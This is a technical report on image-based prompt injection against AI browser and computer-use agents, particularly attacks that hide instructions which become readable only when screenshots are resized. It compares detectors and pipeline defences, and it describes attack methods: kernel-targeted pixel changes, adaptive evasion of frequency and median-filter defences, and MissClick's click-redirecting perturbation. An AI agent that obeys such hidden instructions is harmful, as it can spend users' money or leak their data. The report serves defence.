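The more varied a page's text and pictures, the higher its φ. SnapGuard flags any page with a φ below 4,450. Two ordinary pages in the paper score about 17,000, while two attacked pages score 457 and 2,672. Without this measure, the detector's catch rate fell from 66 to 49 per cent.

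Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 2,185 malicious and 948 clean images. It caught 66 per cent of the attacks, averaged over eight types, and raised false alarms on 9 per cent of the clean images. It took 1.81 seconds per image on an ordinary processor, almost all of it for text recognition. GPT-4o, asked to find injections in the same images, caught 55 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds per image.

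The averages combine very different results for different attacks. SnapGuard caught 70 to 82 per cent of each of six types of attack, most of which put readable instructions or fake interface elements on the page. It caught 53 per cent of the WebInject pages, which carry a computed perturbation and which GPT-4o missed entirely. It caught only 13 per cent of one set of screenshots with altered product pictures. Since SnapGuard also flagged 14 per cent of clean screenshots, it was no better than chance on that attack.

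Du and colleagues mention that a detector may face rescaled and low-resolution screenshots, but their robustness test only added random noise. The F1 score stayed at about 0.8. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Noise doesn't change the size of letters, so the test is weak evidence of how SnapGuard would handle 3-pixel text. Shrinking would also change the gradients, and the fixed threshold might no longer suit them.

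Chen and colleagues, from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, trained a detector on far more realistic material. *BrowseSafe++* contains 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector cannot succeed just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer. Most of the injections come from real websites that a deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026.

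The screenshot detector in the BrowseSafe-Guard system is a small model with 0.8 billion parameters. It receives a 512 by 512 thumbnail and a series of overlapping tiles, each as wide as the page and 1,536 pixels high. It scores every piece and keeps the highest score, so one suspicious tile is enough to flag the page.

On 9,175 test pairs, it reached an F1 of 93.32 out of 100 with false alarms on 6.08 per cent of clean pages, at about 0.18 seconds per page. Those figures imply that it caught about 93 per cent of the attacks. General models did much worse when they were simply asked to check the screenshots:

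| Model | F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 93.32 | 6.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.70 | 28.08% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.81 | 33.83% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.53 | 6.72% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 34.46 | 12.47% |

These models differed in how much of their text performance they kept on screenshots. Flash-Lite scored nearly as well on screenshots as on its best text format, while GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell by half. All of them are small or inexpensive, so the comparison does not show what the best current models could do with screenshots.

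The team kept a pair in the benchmark only if a checking model found the injection in all four versions of the page (the HTML code, two text formats and the screenshot). This makes the comparison between formats fair, but it removes most cases where one version shows something that another hides. The high score is therefore weak evidence about detecting attacks that depend on the agent's resize. The thumbnail might reveal some of these attacks, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

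### Looking for traces of a scaling attack

An image-scaling attack leaves marks in the full-size image because the attacker must alter the pixels that resizing will use. Two studies tested ways to detect those marks without reading any words.

*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) combines three tests and flags an image if at least two of them do. The first shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. A clean photograph comes back slightly blurred, while an attack image comes back as the hidden picture. The second replaces each pixel with the darkest one in its neighbourhood, which tends to reveal the hidden picture. The third looks for bright points in the image's frequency spectrum, a chart of how strongly each repeating pattern is present.

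Decamouflage set its thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested them on another, with 1,000 attack images and 1,000 clean ones. When the thresholds were chosen without any attack images, it missed 0.3 per cent of the attacks and flagged 0.1 per cent of the clean photographs. Its three tests together took less than 174 milliseconds on an ordinary PC.

One of the three methods, counting bright points in the spectrum, did no better than guessing in a 2023 detection study by Quiring and colleagues, although Kim and colleagues had reported 98.9 per cent accuracy for it. Many ordinary pictures also have such points, for example a photograph of a car's radiator grille.

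Quiring and colleagues improved the test by calculating where the points should be. If an image n pixels wide shrinks to n′ pixels, the attacker alters pixels at intervals of n/n′. That pattern repeats n′ times across the image, so it produces peaks at distances of

n′, 2n′, 3n′ and so on

from the centre of the spectrum, as far as the spectrum extends. For a 1920-pixel image that shrinks to 480, the horizontal peaks are at 480 and 960. A peak anywhere else is probably part of the picture.

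The team tested its methods on 585 attack images and 585 clean ones for each combination of library and kernel, using half of them to set thresholds. When the attack replaced the whole picture, the best method made no errors. Decamouflage's method of shrinking and enlarging the image was still 98.5 per cent accurate.

Attacks on a small area, which are closer to a few hidden words on a screenshot, were harder to detect. The test altered a patch covering less than half a per cent of the shrunken image. The best frequency method was 89.8 per cent accurate, and two methods that compare the image piece by piece were about 76 per cent accurate. Half of the images were clean and the detectors rarely flagged those, so these figures imply that the frequency method caught about 81 per cent of the attacks and the other two only a little over half. Shrinking and enlarging the whole image, which had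 worked very well before, was no better than guessing.

The frequency methods also failed against attackers who knew about them. The method that had made no errors fell to 62 per cent accuracy on whole-picture attacks, and 99 per cent of those attacks still worked, though the images lost some brightness and contrast. Comparing an image with a copy that has been shrunk and then enlarged should be much harder to defeat, because if shrinking reveals a different picture, enlarging it will not hide the difference. Quiring and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of test together.

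These results all come from photographs, and screenshots could cause many more false alarms. In *Decamouflage*, a clean photograph that had been shrunk and enlarged differed from the original by an average squared error of about 219, and one version of the test flagged anything above 1,715. Fine black strokes spaced four pixels apart on white turn plain grey when the image shrinks by a factor of 4, which gives an error of about 12,000. A page with such strokes covering 15 per cent of its area would exceed the threshold without any attack. A developer would have to set new thresholds using ordinary screenshots and measure the false alarms again.

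The detector must also receive the image as it was before the agent resized it, and know the target size. A monitor that gets only the image passed to the model cannot run these tests.

### Comparing an image at several sizes

Textured scenes do not depend on individual pixels, so they contain no regular grid of altered pixels to detect. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called ScaleGuard that instead checks whether an image's meaning changes with its size. It compares one 512-pixel view with nine smaller ones, made by resizing the image to 256, 128 and 64 pixels with each of three methods (area, bicubic and Lanczos). It rejects the image if text missing from the large view appears consistently in the small ones.

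The team used 30 attack images and 30 matching clean ones to set the thresholds, then tested ScaleGuard on 70 of each. An attack succeeded if the model read the words only in the small version. Without ScaleGuard, 43 of the 70 attacks (61.4 per cent) succeeded, compared with 17 (24.3 per cent) with it. ScaleGuard rejected no clean images and 28 attack images, two of which would have failed anyway.

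The team then retrained the image generator for one short round, using attacks that had escaped ScaleGuard, and tested it on new scenes. The retrained attack succeeded in 17 of 40 attempts (42.5 per cent) without the detector and 6 of 40 (15.0 per cent) with it. The detector rejected none of the 40 clean images. This is encouraging, but a persistent attacker could retrain the generator for longer.

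Both samples are small. No false alarms in 70 images is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 4 per cent, and the clean images were textured scenes, not web pages. With a stricter judge of what counted as reading the words, ScaleGuard cut the success rate from 15.7 to 5.7 per cent in the first test and from 17.5 to 7.5 per cent in the second. The second test had too few successes to rule out chance as the cause of the drop.

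ScaleGuard probably takes a lot of computation, although Zhao and colleagues do not report its running time. It reads every image ten times, so a task with 50 screenshots would need 500 readings. It would also have to use other sizes for full screenshots, or check the pictures within them separately, because shrinking a whole screen to 64 pixels would make it unreadable.

The team also did not test ScaleGuard on pixel-exact attacks. Each of these works with only one kernel and one output size, so it might appear in none of ScaleGuard's nine small views, or in too few to count as consistent. Giving a monitor the agent's actual model view to compare with the source would be safer for these attacks.

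The table puts the detectors side by side. Their tests used different attacks, so the catch rates do not rank them.

| Detector | What it receives | Attacks caught | False alarms | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decamouflage | Source image | 99.7%, whole picture replaced | 0.1% | Under 0.174 seconds on a PC |
| Best 2023 frequency method for small areas | Source image and target size | About 81% | About 1% | No model needed |
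| ScaleGuard | One large and nine small views | 40% of all, 60% of those that worked | 0 of 70 | Ten readings by a model |
| SnapGuard | Raw screenshot | 66% | 9% | 1.81 seconds on a PC |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Thumbnail and large tiles | About 93% | 6% | 0.18 seconds |

### The cost of false alarms

An agent looks at many pages, most of them harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate matters. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an injection. A detector with BrowseSafe-Guard's error rates would catch nearly all the injections, but about 98 of every 100 alarms would be false. If errors on different pages were independent, an agent that visited 20 clean pages would have a 71 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

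Perplexity's data suggest that this happens in practice. To build *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues started with about 603,000 pages that the classifier in a deployed browser agent had flagged, and added others that matched suspicious phrases. They removed duplicates and asked three large models whether each page contained an attempt to redirect an agent. Only 58,036 pages passed. By this strict standard, which may have excluded some real attempts, at most about a tenth of the flagged pages contained an injection.

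A monitor that stops the agent at every alarm would be hard to use at such rates. A milder response is less disruptive when the alarm is false, but relies more on the agent's judgement when the alarm is real.

### Providers' own classifiers

Anthropic uses the milder response to a suspected injection. Its documentation says classifiers automatically scan what the computer-use tools return, including screenshots. If they detect a possible injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user before acting on it. This scanning appears to cover zoomed crops, since they are also images that a tool returns. If so, the classifiers would also scan an injection that appears in a zoomed crop but not in the overview.

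The classifiers are free and on by default with Anthropic's official tool. In its May 2026 guidance, Anthropic invited developers who had built their own computer or browser tools to apply for access. Customers can ask Anthropic to switch the classifiers off, for example when no person is available to answer the model's questions. The company advises keeping other precautions even when the classifiers are on.

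Anthropic's description does not give the size of the image that the classifiers receive or the kernel that produces it, so customers cannot tell whether the classifiers receive the same image as the agent or a smaller copy. More of this information is public for BrowseSafe-Guard, but its paper describes it as a research detector and does not say that Perplexity's products use it.

The published figures for Anthropic's protection measure the whole system, not the classifiers alone. VentureBeat reported results from the company's February 2026 system card for an agent that operates a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

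For its Chrome extension, Anthropic tested several models against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. It compared the model alone with the same model under older and newer safeguards, and reported that the newer safeguards were substantially better. This comparison is more informative than a single overall score because it separates the effect of the safeguards from the model's own resistance.

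More recent models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios with Claude Opus 5. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. These results are strong evidence of progress against the injections tested, such as hidden text on a web page. They do not show how often a classifier catches an instruction that appears only after a screenshot is shrunk, because the reported scores do not separate attacks by whether the words are readable in the original image or only in the shrunken one.

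## Pipeline designs that reduce the risk

A developer can change the pipeline so that fewer altered images succeed as attacks, or limit what the agent can do when one succeeds. These measures can supplement a detector, which can respond only after an altered image has arrived.

### Kernels that weight pixels evenly

Against image-scaling attacks, Quiring and colleagues recommend area averaging, which weights every source pixel equally. They count Pillow's anti-aliased kernels as robust too.

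The team also tested attackers who knew which kernel they faced. Against Pillow, the attacker could freely change two pixels under each kernel and change the rest by at most 10 levels, a limit meant to keep the hidden picture faint. The classifier recognised the hidden picture in none of the bilinear attempts and in 1 of 120 bicubic attempts, and that one left obvious traces. Against area averaging, the attacker could pair each hidden picture with the photograph it most resembled. Even in the 100 best pairs, the gentler attack changed the photograph about as much as shifting every pixel by 40 levels, and the hidden picture was visible every time.

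Even with a robust kernel, traces of the attack remain in the shrunken image, and they sometimes caused the classifier to misread it. As Quiring and colleagues note in their 2023 detection study, the kernel also does not show that anyone attempted an attack, so a developer who wants to find the attacker still needs a detector.

Even weighting can also blur fine detail, but this seems to have little effect on clicking. Anthropic reports that Pillow's Lanczos kernel, the macOS tool sips and other common resize algorithms gave identical results in its internal tests. It gives no figures, does not say whether it tested area averaging, and measured clicks rather than the reading of small print. Still, a developer who now uses an unsafe kernel has little reason to keep it.

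Area averaging allows exact collisions at whole-number scale factors. *Certified Interface Aliases* ruled out such collisions for anti-aliased Lanczos at every tested factor from 1.5 to 3.01, the range most common for screenshots. Quiring and colleagues left Lanczos out of their main tests because it behaved much like bicubic, and people always spotted the hidden picture with Pillow's bicubic kernel. Pillow's Lanczos, which Anthropic's sample code uses, is therefore a reasonable default for a large screen.

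That choice does more to remove a mathematical guarantee than to reduce the practical danger. A pattern that almost cancels may change a few output pixels by one brightness level, which is unlikely to affect the model's response.

### Repairing the pixels a kernel relies on

Developers who cannot replace a weak kernel can repair the image before scaling it. Quiring and colleagues identify the source pixels the kernel will use, then replace each one with the median of a window around it. The window measures twice the scale factor in each direction and excludes the other pixels the kernel uses, since an attacker may have altered those too. A faster version uses a random pixel from the window instead of the median.

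Both filters stopped every standard attack in the team's tests. The median filter also restored the classifier's original answer for at least 99.6 per cent of attack images. It left the answer unchanged for about 99 per cent of ordinary photographs, compared with 89 to 98 per cent for the random filter. Either filter took roughly a tenth as long to run as the classifier.

An attacker who knows about the median filter can also alter the surrounding pixels. These attacks began to work only when the attacker could change about 40 per cent of each window, and even changing 20 per cent left clear traces.

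*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) showed that an attacker can get past the median filter by hiding an adversarial perturbation instead of a whole picture. The perturbation needs only small changes in the shrunken image. Suppose a window holds the values 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, so its median is 50. Raising the median to 90 means changing four of the nine pixels, but raising it to 53 means changing only one.

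The attacker saw only the classifier's final label and searched for a perturbation by submitting altered images. An attack succeeded if the classifier mislabeled the image while the perturbation stayed within a fixed limit, adjusted for image size.

| Target of the attack | Success after 10,000 queries | Success after 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, no resize | 33.0% | 53.0% |
| Classifier behind an unprotected resize | 74.0% | 90.0% |
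| Classifier behind a resize with the median filter | 39.2% | 67.0% |

The median filter removed most, but not all, of the advantage that the resize gave the attacker. Three detectors from *Decamouflage* also failed to stop the joint attack. The random filter removed the resize advantage because it is equally likely to choose any pixel in its window. Its output is therefore, on average, the plain mean of the window, the same as area averaging, and the attacker has no favoured pixels in which to hide anything. Even a perfect resize, however, leaves the attacker with an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which worked in a third to a half of cases (first row of the table).

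These tests used photographs, and the median filter would probably do badly on screenshots. At a scale factor of 3, its window is 6 pixels wide. A black stroke one or two pixels wide fills well under half of that window, so the median is white and most of the stroke disappears. Changing the kernel is the better fix for an agent that has to read text.

### Avoiding the resize

Trail of Bits considers it a mistake to search for the least vulnerable kernel, because implementations differ and the attacks are not limited to the three kernels its tool covers. It recommends limiting upload dimensions and not downscaling at all, which removes the step that can change an image's content.

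Refusing images above a size limit inconveniences users, whose phone photographs often exceed such limits. A user whose file is refused will shrink it with another program, which may make the hidden words appear, but the user can then inspect the shrunken file. For screenshots, a refusal by the provider's servers only moves the resizing into the agent software, as happens with Anthropic's current computer-use tool.

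A developer can avoid the problem more neatly by running the agent on a virtual display of the size the model accepts. The browser lays out the page for a 1280 by 720 screen, with text at its normal size, and the agent software sends the screenshot unchanged. The browser may still shrink a picture on the page and reveal hidden words in it, but those words then appear on the display, where a person or a monitoring system is as likely to read them as the model is. Less of the page fits on the screen, however, so the agent has to scroll more.

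If a product must shrink images, Trail of Bits recommends showing users the result, even in command-line tools and APIs. A preview would have exposed the sharp red-and-black text in Trail of Bits' own demonstrations. However, previews only help if they show the image after every resize, including any on the provider's servers, and someone looks at them. A user can realistically check one uploaded photograph, but not 50 screenshots that an agent takes while the user is away. Previews also do little against faint text, which people overlook at any size, and a preview alone cannot show what the resize erased.

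### Higher resolution

Raising the size limit reduces the scale factor and the number of surplus pixels. It also helps the agent with its ordinary work. Anthropic recommends 1920 by 1080 for Claude Opus 4.7 because it found a meaningful improvement over 1280 by 720.

The drawback of larger screenshots is that they need more patches. Claude's patches are 28 pixels wide, so a 1280 by 720 screenshot needs 46 columns and 26 rows, and a 1920 by 1080 screenshot needs 69 columns and 39 rows.

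| Model | 1280 × 720 | 1920 × 1080 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,196 patches | 2,691 patches | 2.25 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 920 patches | 2,040 patches | 2.2 times |

If the software sends each screenshot only once, the larger size raises Claude's total over a 50-screenshot task from about 60,000 patches to 135,000. Many agents resend recent screenshots at every step, which multiplies both totals.

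The available measurements do not show that higher resolution also helps attackers, but it might, because a resize that averages pixels weakens fine perturbations that a full-size image would keep. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (2025) tested OS-Atlas and UGround, two open-weight models that turn a screenshot and an instruction into a click position. The attack only had to make the click miss its intended target.

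| Model | Resolution | Correct clicks without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | High | 82.3% | 59.0% |
| OS-Atlas | Low | 44.9% | 63.4% |
| UGround | High | 86.8% | 41.3% |
| UGround | Low | 70.2% | 70.9% |

Both models were harder to attack at high resolution, probably because an attack can easily divert a model from a button it can barely detect at low resolution. That effect may outweigh any protection from shrinking the image, but the comparison does not separate the two.

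Neither resolution made the models safe. Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, attacked the same two models with changes of at most 16 levels per colour value and no scaling trick. These models write a coordinate one digit at a time, and an error in the hundreds digit moves the click a hundred times as far as the same error in the last digit. To send the click to a chosen place, the attack therefore minimises

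−Σ a log p ÷ Σ a,

where p is the probability of the wanted digit and a is its place value, 100, 10 or 1. Aiming for the right average position would not be enough. If the model gives the digit 1 a probability of 48 per cent, 8 a probability of 16 and 9 a probability of 36, the average is exactly 5, but the model writes 1.

The click landed in the attacker's chosen element in 44.9 per cent of 896 tasks on OS-Atlas and 62.7 per cent on UGround. In one example, a click meant for a quantity field went to the checkout button. The attacker needs the model's weights and control over the whole screenshot, which an advertiser does not have. But no choice of kernel would prevent this attack, since it does not rely on surplus pixels.

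### Random sizes and random padding

A developer can also make the resize unpredictable. Suppose an attacker prepares an image for a scale factor of exactly 3, but the agent software shrinks the screen to 1259 pixels wide instead of 1280. The factor becomes 3.05, so after 20 output pixels the sampling point has drifted by a whole source pixel and lands on pixels that the attacker meant the resize to discard. Random padding instead adds a few blank pixels at the top and left, which moves the patch grid but leaves the text at its original size.

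Resizing every screenshot in a session to the same randomly chosen size is safer than drawing a new size for each one. If an attack works at one of 50 equally likely sizes and its image stays on the screen for ten screenshots, drawing a new size each time gives it an 18 per cent chance of working at least once. With one random size for the whole session, the chance is 2 per cent.

Randomness is much less effective against attacks that still work when the image size changes, such as textured scenes and perturbations trained on many crops. It also does not reliably prevent exact collisions with box and bilinear kernels.

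Random resizing and padding need not reduce click accuracy in principle, because the software knows the scale factor and the padding and can convert each click exactly. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on a working agent. The nearest evidence comes from *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025), which describes a click model whose developers randomly resized and padded every training screenshot. This significantly improved the model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with high-resolution screens, while random cropping made little difference. A model trained this way should cope with random sizes in use, but one trained on a few standard sizes might not.

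Hu and colleagues propose randomised preprocessing for another purpose, to stop outsiders from working out the patch size and input resolution. They also suggest cutting patches with convolutional layers, which could preserve the edges that their test exploits, and limiting suspicious series of queries. They tested none of these defences, and the benefit would be small for commercial models whose providers publish the patch size and input resolution.

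### Limits on what the agent may do

Trail of Bits says the strongest defence is a system design in which text inside an image cannot trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation, rather than any of its image measures. This rule applies whether the text is hidden, faint or in plain view, so it does not need updating when somebody finds a new way to hide words. Narrow permissions protect the user further, because an agent with no access to the user's email cannot leak it, whatever input the model receives.

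In the attack described in *MissClick*, the model tries to click the quantity field, so a confirmation message based on the model's own description would look harmless. The software should instead look up which element lies at the click coordinates and ask for approval if that element places an order.

Even with a well-designed confirmation step, users may approve a bad purchase. WebMirage made agents choose the attacker's product, and a user who asked for "a good desk lamp" may approve the wrong lamp without checking it. If the resize erased a condition of sale, the agent's summary will leave it out. Showing the user a full-size picture of the order page would help with both problems, but it would give the user more to read. Asking for confirmation before every click would leave the user with no time saved.

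Fixing the pipeline has the advantage of requiring nothing from the user. Developers can switch to a safer kernel with one line of code, and matching the display to the model's input size gives the agent, the monitor and the user the same picture to check. Developers can also test in advance whether the fix works, because the arithmetic of a resize is fully known. The argument for limiting the agent's actions is that most of the attacks with measured success against agents, such as altered product photographs and faint text, do not depend on a weak kernel.

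For an agent that can spend money or send data, limits on its actions should come first, because they are the only measure here that still works after the model has been fooled. A chat product without tools has few actions to restrict, and the main harm is a misleading answer, so capping image size and showing users the image the model receives help more.
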